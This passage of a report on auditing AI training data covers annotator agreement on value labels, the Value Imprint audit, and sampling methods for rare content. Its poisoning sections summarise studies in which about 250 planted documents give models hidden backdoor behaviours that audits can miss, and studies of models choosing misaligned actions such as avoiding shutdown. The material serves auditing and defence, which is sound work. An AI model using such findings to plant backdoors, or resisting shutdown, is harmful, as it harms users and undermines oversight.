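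That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't rule out errors that favour one side, such as the models' stronger reaction to party names in the Austrian immigration experiment. The human standard was also low, because the three coders, who were the paper's own authors, deliberately did no training and discussed no difficult cases. A well-trained team would probably agree more.

Better instructions greatly improved agreement. For one task, about whether US officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the coding rules to clarify definitions and add guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts. They had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, which may explain part of the gain. But alpha also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64, for several models without this advantage. Two small models got worse,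 perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to follow.

When some texts remain ambiguous under clear rules, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label on each one. The lower end is the share if none of the ambiguous texts have the property, and the upper end is the share if all of them do. If 30 of 1,000 documents are clearly right-leaning and another 20 could reasonably go either way, the range is 3 to 5 percent before any allowance for sampling error. If a rule allowed at most 4 percent, whether the dataset passed would depend on how the auditor labelled those 20 documents.

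## Labelling human values in preference data

Preference datasets are small enough for people to label a useful share of them by hand, but human values are harder to define than support for a party or a policy. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) carried out one of the first audits of the values in such data. Justice and rights were the rarest of seven values, at 3.12 percent of the records they labelled by hand.

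### How Value Imprint works

Most of the records came from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, for which people compared two replies from an AI assistant and picked the more helpful or harmless one. The letters RLHF stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on such choices. The audit had seven steps:

1. The researchers searched nine journals for "human value", kept 120 of 2,326 papers as relevant to AI, and grouped their themes into seven values.
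2. Five researchers practised labelling together and discussed their differences over several rounds.
3. All five independently labelled the same 200 records and reached an alpha of 0.85.
4. They labelled 6,501 random records from hh-rlhf, giving each record the one value that seemed dominant. They settled difficult cases by discussion, by refining the codebook or by asking a third annotator.
5. They trained a small language model on 80 percent of these labels and tested it on the rest. It was about 80 percent accurate.
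6. They ran this classifier on 410,284 records from hh-rlhf and two other datasets.
7. They checked 500 of its outputs by hand and judged 84 percent correct.

The table shows the hand labels and the classifier's test score for each value. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, and a perfect score is 1.

| Value | Records | Share | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 2,403 | 36.96% | 0.83 |
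| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% | 0.82 |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% | 0.81 |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% | 0.81 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% | 0.63 |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% | 0.65 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% | 0.88 |

These labels identify the value at stake in a conversation, not whether the assistant upheld it. In one record labelled "civility and tolerance", a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant goes along with the request.

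The audit's percentages also mostly describe what users asked about and reveal little about what the human judges preferred. The classifier produced almost the same results for the replies the judges chose and the replies they rejected. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84 percent of the chosen versions and 33.71 percent of the rejected ones, and justice made up 1.76 percent of both. The two versions share the user's prompt, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may not have processed the replies that differed. For WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of compared answers, the researchers used only the first answer in each pair, whether or not the judges had preferred it.

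Later work comes closer to measuring the judges' own values. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a method by Findeis and colleagues for finding the rules that best explain which answers people picked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) hand-codes open-ended data from PRISM, another preference dataset.

### Whether justice is really rare

Sampling error is small. With 203 justice records out of 6,501 labelled by hand, the 95 percent interval is about 2.7 to 3.6 percent. The classifier found a much lower share in the full dataset, 1.76 percent. If the hand-labelled share is right, the classifier missed at least 44 percent of the justice records, and more if any of the records it flagged were wrong.

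That is hard to reconcile with its F1 of 0.88, the best score for any value:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (flagged records + records with the value)

Correct flags can't outnumber flagged records, so an F1 of 0.883 is possible only if the number of flagged records is between 79 and 127 percent of the true number. At a true share of 3.12 percent, the classifier should have flagged between 2.5 and 3.9 percent of records. The test set contained only about 41 justice records, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either the classifier did worse on the full dataset than in the test, or the hand-labelled sample contained an unusually high number of justice records.

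The order of the two most common values also differed. Information seeking was six points ahead of wisdom and knowledge in the hand labels, but two points behind it in the classifier's labels for the chosen replies.

Justice is uncommon by either count, but its percentage depends heavily on the codebook. Each record gets only one value, so a practical question about tenants' rights may count as information seeking rather than justice. More than two thirds of the records fall under the two values concerned with information. Among the other 2,099 records, justice accounts for almost 10 percent.

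### What an accuracy of 84 percent allows

Overall accuracy barely measures how well a classifier detects a value this rare. A confusion matrix, which compares the true labels with the classifier's labels, shows why. The table summarises the matrices for three imaginary classifiers, each run on 10,000 records, 300 of which are about justice.

| | Errors balance | Justice doubles | Justice disappears |
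|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, labelled justice | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| Justice, labelled another value | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Another value, labelled justice | 30 | 330 | 0 |
| Another value, confused with a third | 1,540 | 1,240 | 1,300 |
| Another value, labelled correctly | 8,130 | 8,130 | 8,400 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Reported share of justice | 3% | 6% | 0% |

An auditor who knew only the accuracy could not tell these classifiers apart. At 80 percent accuracy, each column would have 400 more errors, but the reported shares could stay the same.

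The hand check of 500 outputs doesn't solve the problem. If the 500 were drawn at random from hh-rlhf, only about nine would carry the justice label. Even if all nine labels were correct, the 95 percent interval for precision would extend down to 66 percent.

The classifier needs a sensitivity of at least 90 percent and a false-positive rate of at most 0.3 percent to keep each kind of error from shifting a 3 percent share by more than a tenth of its size. Information seeking is so common that a false-positive rate of almost 6 percent would inflate its share by no more than a tenth.

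Obi and colleagues report no confusion matrix, but their existing labels would be enough to measure the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate. They could train five versions of the classifier, each on four fifths of the data, and test each on the remaining fifth, which would test all 203 justice records instead of about 41. A sensitivity of 90 percent would then have an interval of roughly 5 points either way, and a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent would have an interval from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

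The other two datasets need their own checks because the classifier was trained only on hh-rlhf. It labelled 0.04 percent of WebGPT, or about eight records, as justice. If the true share were 3 percent, the classifier would have missed almost 99 percent of the justice records. Justice is therefore probably rare in WebGPT under this codebook, but eight flagged records are too few to estimate how rare.

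Accuracy can be misleading when most labels are rare. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier for 54 values that was right on 92 percent of its yes-or-no decisions. On average, each value applied to about 8 percent of the test arguments, so a program that always answered "no" would have been just as accurate. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of arguments expressing a value that it detected, averaged 19 percent.

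### Agreement among people who trained together

An alpha of 0.85 is high for value labels, but it depends very little on agreement about the justice category. If the 200 shared records had the same mix as the full sample, roughly six were about justice. Complete disagreement on all six would have lowered alpha by only about 0.04.

The five researchers worked at the same university and practised on the data together before the test, which also limits what their agreement can show. They rightly conclude only that several coders can apply the labels consistently once they understand the taxonomy. Their agreement does not show whether outsiders would see the same values in the same conversations.

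Some of the published examples suggest that newcomers might not choose the same labels as the researchers. The researchers put a question about where to get a flu vaccine under information seeking, a question about which branch of the military is largest under wisdom and knowledge, and a question about how to lose ten pounds quickly under well-being. A newcomer could reasonably call all three information seeking. The researchers had a rule for such cases, based partly on how urgent and specific the request was. Anyone can learn that rule, but that doesn't mean it matches how most people understand "wisdom".

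An auditor could test this by giving the codebook to people who took no part in the discussions and asking them to label the same 200 records. If they agree with the team only after someone explains the difficult cases, the codebook leaves out part of the definition.

### Agreement among independent labellers

Researchers who collected labels more independently report lower agreement. Several used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human motives into basic values such as security, tradition and benevolence. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve people used a short guide to label Russian texts, and two people chose one of ten Schwartz values for each text. They agreed on 62.4 percent of 1,000 texts, with a kappa of 0.58. The texts were probably easier to label than ordinary conversations, since two language models had already agreed on a main value for each.

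Kiesel and colleagues had three online workers read each of 5,270 short arguments. For each of 54 values, based largely on Schwartz's work, the workers answered whether it might be the reason behind the argument, so they could choose any number of values. Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, averaged 0.49. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues later expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments for ValueEval, a competition in detecting values automatically (*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, 2023).

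Agreement was lower still for the 35,108 tweets that Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues describe in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020). The labels come from moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with a virtue and a vice. Thirteen trained students labelled the tweets, with at least three students labelling each one.

| Material | Labellers | Choice | Agreement |
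|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant conversations (Value Imprint) | 5 researchers who had practised together | One of 7 values | Alpha 0.85 |
| Russian texts | 12 people with a short guide | One of 10 values | Kappa 0.58 |
| Arguments (basis of ValueEval) | 27 selected online workers for most of the data | Any of 54 values | Average alpha 0.49 |
| Tweets (Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus) | 13 trained students | Any of 10 virtues and vices, or non-moral | Kappa 0.16 to 0.38, depending on topic |

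The table doesn't rank the labellers' skill, because they labelled different texts and chose from different sets of labels, and kappa falls when a label is rare. But rarity doesn't explain all of the low scores. A majority vote labelled 39 percent of the tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter" as non-moral, yet the students' kappa for that label was only 0.02.

Values also seem harder to label than other features of the same texts. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators of a Dutch survey on energy policy agreed well on the topic of an answer but much less on the values behind it. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), agreement between annotators was higher on stance (alpha of 0.50) than on acceptability (0.22).

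### Disagreement as noise

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each text has a correct label, which annotators sometimes miss because they are careless or confused. Their remedy is to give annotators better instructions and more training, and to have someone settle the remaining disputes.

The arguments dataset gives this view some support. Workers spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds judging each argument against 54 values, or about three seconds per value. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging so many values at once, and report that workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They suggest training future workers on the arguments that caused the most disagreement. Clearer rules worked in the political task that Nakamura and colleagues revised.

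Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many answers in preference data aren't real preferences, because people will answer questions they have no opinion on. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The results of an audit of those prompts would depend heavily on whether anyone had screened the annotators.

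Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was biased in one direction, so screening out inconsistent people shifts the result. This corrects an error if their answers meant nothing, but it removes a viewpoint if they had real but conflicting concerns.

Training annotators can also create agreement instead of uncovering it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that interface design can lead people to answer as a particular theory of preferences predicts. Hoover and colleagues had a similar concern, so they asked their student annotators to be consistent but warned them against shortcuts that would raise agreement by compromising their own judgement. That warning partly explains their low kappas.

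### Disagreement as information

Other researchers keep every label, because people who disagree about values may each be accurately reporting what they see. Each text then has a distribution of labels, such as 60 percent "justice" and 40 percent "duty". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that people define even a value as widely shared as truthfulness in conflicting ways, which a single label would conceal.

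Keeping every label also keeps every slip. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, offer a way to separate the two by asking people the same question twice. They call the answer a person would give most often the primary label, and estimate how often people depart from it. For a yes-or-no question, if r is the share of repeated questions on which people contradict themselves, the chance of a slip is:

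slip rate = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The share of people whose primary label is "yes" is then:

adjusted share = (observed share − slip rate) / (1 − 2 × slip rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with the slip rate as both the miss rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose 40 percent of labellers say that a record is about justice. If people contradict themselves 18 percent of the time on records like this one, the slip rate is 10 percent and the adjusted share is 37.5 percent, so most of the disagreement is real. If they contradict themselves 48 percent of the time, the slip rate is 40 percent and the adjusted share is zero, so slips alone could explain every "yes".

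On a well-known set of toxic comments, classifiers have reported scores of up to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a program that always predicted the majority label would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels. Scoring against primary labels made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, show that some of the disagreement in the Twitter corpus follows stable patterns. They gave a classifier extra parameters for each annotator, which raised its average F1 for individual labels from 0.63 to 0.73, but it did worse at predicting the combined label for each tweet. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), try to predict which arguments people will label differently. Such predictions could help an auditor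 decide where to collect extra labels.

But a stable pattern isn't necessarily a moral viewpoint. An annotator who misread the codebook will make the same mistake every time, and the repeated-question method will count it as a sincere opinion. In a simpler version of their model, Ren and colleagues represented each annotator only by a general tendency to use some labels more than others. That alone raised F1 to 0.67, and the annotators' raw label frequencies worked about as well as the learned tendencies. Some annotators may just need less evidence than others before they call a tweet moral.

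### How each view changes a verdict

Obi and colleagues suggest that models for certain uses, such as medicine or children's products, should have to meet minimum thresholds for particular values. Suppose a rule requires at least 3 percent of a dataset to concern justice, and ten people label 1,000 random records. All ten mark the same 20 records as justice. Another 40 records get four marks each.

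Suppose ten people label 1,000 records for justice. All ten mark the same 20 records, and four of the ten mark each of another 40. An auditor who treats disagreement as noise takes a majority vote, finds justice in 2 percent of the records, and fails the dataset for having too little. If the auditor keeps the individual labels instead, the result depends on who marked the 40 disputed records. If the same four people marked all of them, those four find justice in 6 percent of the records and the other six find it in 2 percent, so the dataset passes only on the first group's labels. If the marks are spread evenly over the ten people, each person finds 3.6 percent, so the dataset passes on every individual's labels but fails on the majority vote.

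Repeating the questions would show whether the disagreements over the 40 records were slips. If they weren't, the auditor can ask the four people to explain their labels. If someone misread the codebook, the auditor has a reason to correct the labels. If the codebook allows both readings, the rule has to specify whose reading counts or require the dataset to pass for each group.

Studies combine annotators' labels by different rules. Hoover and colleagues counted a virtue or vice as present if at least half the annotators marked it, so a two-two tie counted as "yes". For tweets about the 2016 US election, 61 percent of the 2,979 labels decided by an even number of annotators were such ties, and a strict majority rule would have removed them. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) uses the same corpus but counts a foundation as present if even one annotator marked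 it.

The choice of annotators can matter as much as the rule for counting their labels. The research institute Stanford HAI describes jury learning, a system in which content moderators choose the mix of annotators whose predicted opinions decide each case. In a test, moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and 14 percent of the toxicity decisions changed. If an auditor publishes each annotator's labels and any background information the annotators agree to share, readers can recalculate a verdict for a different jury.

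## Rare documents that a clean sample cannot exclude

Disagreements over labels matter only if the sample contains the content the auditor is looking for. When that content is very rare, an auditor may read thousands of documents without finding any, and then has to decide how much this shows about the full dataset.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor reads n random documents, labels them all correctly and finds none with the property. If the true prevalence is p, each document has a probability of 1 − p of lacking the property, so:

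chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^n

The 95 percent upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data*, which applies it to very large datasets, credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 4,000 items, the number in China's human check, the bound is 0.075 percent, or 750,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 1.15 million documents.

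The rule assumes that the readers miss nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harmful events. If the readers recognise only half of the relevant documents, the bound doubles to 0.15 percent. If they can't recognise the content at all, a clean sample gives no bound.

An auditor can also use the rule to choose a sample size. To show that the prevalence is below 0.01 percent, the auditor needs a sample of 30,000 documents with no hits. This is a strict test, because even if the true prevalence is a tenth of that limit, the sample has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one hit.

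### How few planted documents can matter

Anyone can publish text on the web hoping that developers will train on it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a narrow hidden behaviour. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not.

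The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect of the 250 documents. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, while the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

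If the number of documents that matters stays fixed, the share an auditor has to detect shrinks as the corpus grows. The table shows the chance that a random sample from a billion documents contains at least one of 250 planted ones.

| Documents in the sample | Chance of including a planted document |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 2.8 million | 50% |
| 12 million | 95% |

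At a minute per document, 100 people would need about a year to read 12 million documents. An auditor who draws a clean sample of 4,000 learns almost nothing about whether the 250 documents are there.

The sample needed to find a fixed number of documents grows in proportion to the corpus, even though corpus size hardly affects the precision of an estimated share. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 documents, an auditor must sample about 1.2 percent of the corpus. For Dolma, that is more than 50 million documents.

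Sampling whole files can make detection much less likely. Suppose all 250 documents are in one of 1,000 equal shards, perhaps because they came from the same website. An auditor who reads every document in ten random shards, 10 million in total, has a 1 percent chance of finding them. Drawing 10 million documents individually at random from the whole dataset would give a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

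### Adding a classifier

A classifier can cover far more text than human readers can. If an auditor runs one on a random 10 percent of the billion documents, that sample will contain about 25 of the planted ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would be excellent for subtle content, the classifier will also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Even if it flags all 25 planted documents, its precision is only 0.025 percent.

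The auditor can't tell from the number of flags that anything is wrong. Health officials face the same problem when they try to show that they have eliminated a disease. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, about a tapeworm infection, uses the flagged-share formula to calculate how many positive tests to expect. Here the auditor would expect 100,000 flags from a corpus with no planted documents and 100,025 from one with 250. Chance alone moves the total by about 600 either way. A false-positive rate of 0.101 percent instead of 0.1 percent would add 1,000 flags.

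Reading the flagged documents is more useful than counting them. Planted documents are about a thousand times as common among the flagged documents as in the whole corpus, so the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of finding one by reading about 11,000 flagged documents in random order. At a minute each, that would take roughly 190 hours.

This works only if both the classifier and the reader can recognise a planted document. A detector built for extremist politics may miss text planted for some other purpose. If it detects one planted document in ten, the flagged set will contain two or three of them on average and none about 8 percent of the time.

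An auditor who knows a phrase or web address to look for should search the entire corpus rather than a sample, as DFRLab did with the Pravda network's domain in Common Crawl's index. Finding nothing would rule out only the phrases and addresses searched for.

### How far the 250-document result goes

The threshold of 250 documents may not be universal. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the planted behaviour as low-stakes in its summary and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but they did not test whether such a behaviour would survive the full training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a planted behaviour could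 survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that it was stronger in the larger ones.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fine-tuning set sometimes strengthened the effect of planted examples and sometimes weakened it. So an auditor can't assume that a given number of planted documents is always harmless or always effective.

### Planted opinions and errors

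Value audits usually look for opinions, which are different from hidden behaviours. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closer to this case. The researchers added short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the trained model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

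| Planted share of training tokens | Preference after pretraining | Preference after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

After pretraining, the smallest share produced more than half the effect of a share 100 times larger. Lowering the limit from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent would therefore have hardly reduced the effect.

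Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, in which the model learned from example conversations with no planted text. The remaining shift of two or three points may be partly noise, since the test used only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies. At the highest share, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of its original shift, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14 percent. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more affected after later training, so model size may not change the risk in a consistent way.

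False statements can also affect a model when they make up a small share of its training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports that replacing 0.001 percent of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. If the same share of documents contained misinformation, a sample of 4,000 would include none of them 96 percent of the time. An auditor would need to sample about 300,000 documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

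Other kinds of damage depend more directly on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsened a model's predictions of ordinary text. They found that this approximately followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the exponent a were 1, doubling the corrupted share would double the damage, and if a were 2, it would quadruple it. Halder and colleagues found that a was not a whole number and that both C and a varied with model size and changed during training. A developer could use a curve relating damage to the corrupted share to choose a limit on corrupted data, but would have to measure that curve for the specific model.

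### Text about misbehaving AI

The best evidence on diffuse content comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power makes models behave worse. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text related to AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text after a keyword blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they used unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which described misbehaving AI for one model and well-behaved AI for the other.

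The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and a choice of two actions in each, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
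|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. Removing that text lowered the share of misaligned answers by 14 points on the first set of questions, while adding documents about well-behaved AI, at 1 percent of the data, lowered it by 36. An audit that only set a limit on negative text about AI would have rated the filtered corpus as better, although training on the unfiltered corpus with the added documents produced much better answers. The added documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action and then rejected it, so a keyword audit could easily flag the text that helped.

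Some of this difference remained after the researchers trained the models as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model given documents about well-behaved AI. After this training, the model given documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the model trained on unfiltered text, though it had been worse before. A harmful effect measured right after pretraining may therefore not predict how the finished model behaves.

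The timing of the text also matters. In another version, the researchers added documents about well-behaved AI only in a short final stage before assistant training, and these made up less than 0.1 percent of all the text the model had read. After assistant training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had read about ten times as many such documents throughout training. An auditor who reports one prevalence for all the training data would miss the effect of timing, so each training stage needs its own figure.

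### What the blocklist flagged

The 9.30 percent figure is not the prevalence of text about misbehaving AI. Some terms on the blocklist, such as "large language models" and the names of AI companies, flagged a document on their own. Others had to appear together, such as "robot" and "dangerous", so a review of a robot vacuum cleaner could match if it warned that stairs were dangerous.

To check the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand. They classed 230 as being about misaligned AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data.

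With no misses among 230 documents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.3 percent for the miss rate. But that bound is valid only for a fresh random sample of relevant documents, and the researchers had designed the list around these documents. They had also found many of them by searching for science fiction terms or taking articles from collections about AI safety. The test therefore can't show how often the list misses stories that are about machines but never use the expected words.

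They accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible. Most of the flagged documents were technical documents, articles and essays about science, software, biology, the military or government. "Machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common matches. One flagged document was a podcast transcript made up mostly of an advertisement for a course on professional networking.

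If 1 percent of the training text were about misbehaving AI and the list missed none of it, the list's precision would be about 11 percent. Tice and colleagues say the list is probably unsuitable for training commercial models. The list also makes the filtering result harder to interpret, because the filter removed a lot of ordinary science and software text and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. Either change could have contributed to the fall from 45 to 31 percent.

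### Choosing a tolerable prevalence

An auditor can use sampling theory to work out how many documents to read for a given limit on the share of unwanted content, but the limit has to come from training experiments. A developer could train otherwise identical models on data with different shares of that content, decide how much change in behaviour is acceptable, and find the highest share that keeps the change within that range. If that share were 1 percent, reading about 300 random documents and finding none of the content would show that a corpus was below the limit. If it were 250 documents in a billion, an auditor could not practically read enough random documents to show this.

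The limit is likely to be much lower for a planted hidden behaviour than for a diffuse viewpoint. Ordinary text rarely contains anything that competes with a narrow hidden behaviour, while an opinion about taxes competes with thousands of pages that argue the opposite. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. The company preferences show that a planted opinion can have a measurable effect at very low shares, at least before instruction tuning.

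Even the basic experiment, varying the share of left-wing or right-wing text while keeping everything else the same, is missing for political viewpoints. Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the political stances in training data and those of the resulting models, but they did not vary that share. The experiment on Chinese state news changed the training text but did not test the share found in a web corpus.

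Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, showed that a small set of documents can temporarily change a model's values. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. This model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so their format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The model also trained on the documents together in a separate stage, so the result doesn't show that 3,000 such documents scattered among a billion others would have any effect.

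These experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters, far behind the best systems of late 2026. The tests were also artificial. Tice and colleagues used questions with two fixed answers, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh used 26 questions graded by a language model, so neither test measured what a model would do over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition, so their error bars cover changes in question wording but not variation between training runs.

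Repeating the training would help with that last problem, but Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from start to finish. Testing five shares with three models each would therefore cost about $525,000, which is too much for most outside auditors but affordable for a large AI company.

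## Combining classifier scores with human labels

Paying people to read documents is the main expense in checking any limit an auditor applies. A classifier can reduce this cost even if it makes many mistakes. The auditor uses the classifier to choose which documents people read, then uses their labels to correct the classifier's count.

### A worked audit of a billion documents

Suppose an auditor has a billion documents and can afford 10,000 human labels. A classifier flags 2 percent of the documents. The auditor then uses stratified sampling, drawing 5,000 random documents from the flagged group and 5,000 from the unflagged group for people to label.

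| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 20 million | 980 million |
| Documents people read | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Documents they find with the property | 2,000 (40%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Estimated number in the corpus | 8 million | 980,000 |
| 95% margin of error | ± 270,000 | ± 860,000 |

Each group's rate counts in proportion to the group's share of the corpus:

prevalence = 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00898, or about 0.90 percent

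The two groups' sampling errors are independent, so their variances add:

standard error = √(0.02² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 5000 + 0.98² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 5000) = 0.00046

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.09 percentage points. If people had read 10,000 documents drawn at random from the whole corpus, the margin would have been about 0.18 points. A random sample would need about 42,000 labels to match the stratified sample's margin.

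The unflagged group accounts for 91 percent of the remaining variance. Each unflagged document that people read stands for 196,000 others, while each flagged one stands for 4,000. One more hit among the unflagged documents would raise the estimate by about 0.02 points.

With only five hits in that group, a symmetric margin is also a rough approximation. The exact binomial interval for five in 5,000 is about 0.03 to 0.23 percent. Accounting for this asymmetry shifts the overall interval from 0.81–0.99 percent to about 0.83–1.03 percent, so its upper end would exceed a limit of 1 percent. The margins below are symmetric for simplicity.

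### Where to spend the labels

The best division of labels follows a rule called Neyman allocation. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) summarises it as assigning more labels to groups in which the outcome varies more. The size of the group also matters:

labels for a group = total labels × (group's share × its standard deviation) / (sum of these products over all groups)

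The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of documents in the group with the property. Multiplying it by the group's share of the corpus gives 0.0098 for the flagged group and 0.0310 for the unflagged group, so about three quarters of the labels should go to unflagged documents. With 2,400 flagged and 7,600 unflagged documents labeled, the margin of error falls from 0.09 to 0.08 percentage points.

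That is a small gain, and it requires a good guess at p before anyone has read any documents. If the auditor guessed that 0.01 percent of unflagged documents had the property instead of 0.1 percent, the formula would give an even split. If the auditor assumed that the classifier missed nothing, all 10,000 labels would go to flagged documents. The resulting estimate would be 0.80 percent with a margin of 0.02 points, which looks precise but leaves out the 980,000 unflagged documents.

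Classifier scores can lead an audit to collect too few human labels from a group. In one test in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), scores close to 1 made one group's labels look almost certain, so the allocation rule cut the group's quota from 25 human labels to five. Human labels in that group still varied enough to add substantial uncertainty to the estimate.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to set the allocation. A small pilot can miss a rare property. If 0.1 percent of unflagged documents have the property, a pilot of 500 unflagged documents will contain none of them 61 percent of the time, so the auditor should keep sampling that group even if the pilot finds none.

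The same paper finds that allocation helps more when there are more score groups. Suppose 80 percent of the missed documents in the worked audit are among the 30 million that scored just below the cut-off. If the auditor makes those 30 million a third group and divides the labels by Neyman's formula, about 3,500 go to flagged documents, 1,700 to the new group and 4,800 to the rest. The margin falls to about 0.06 points.

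### The classifier's average plus a correction

Sometimes the labelled documents are already a simple random sample of the corpus, perhaps because people labelled them for another purpose. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine such a sample with a classifier's output on the rest. For a mean, such as a prevalence, the formula is:

estimate = average prediction over the corpus + average of (human label − prediction) over the labelled documents

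Labels and predictions are 1 for documents with the property and 0 for the others. In the worked audit, the first term is 2 percent. A random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about 120 false alarms and 10 misses, so the correction is (10 − 120) / 10,000, or −1.1 percentage points. Adding the correction to the first term again gives an estimate of 0.9 percent.

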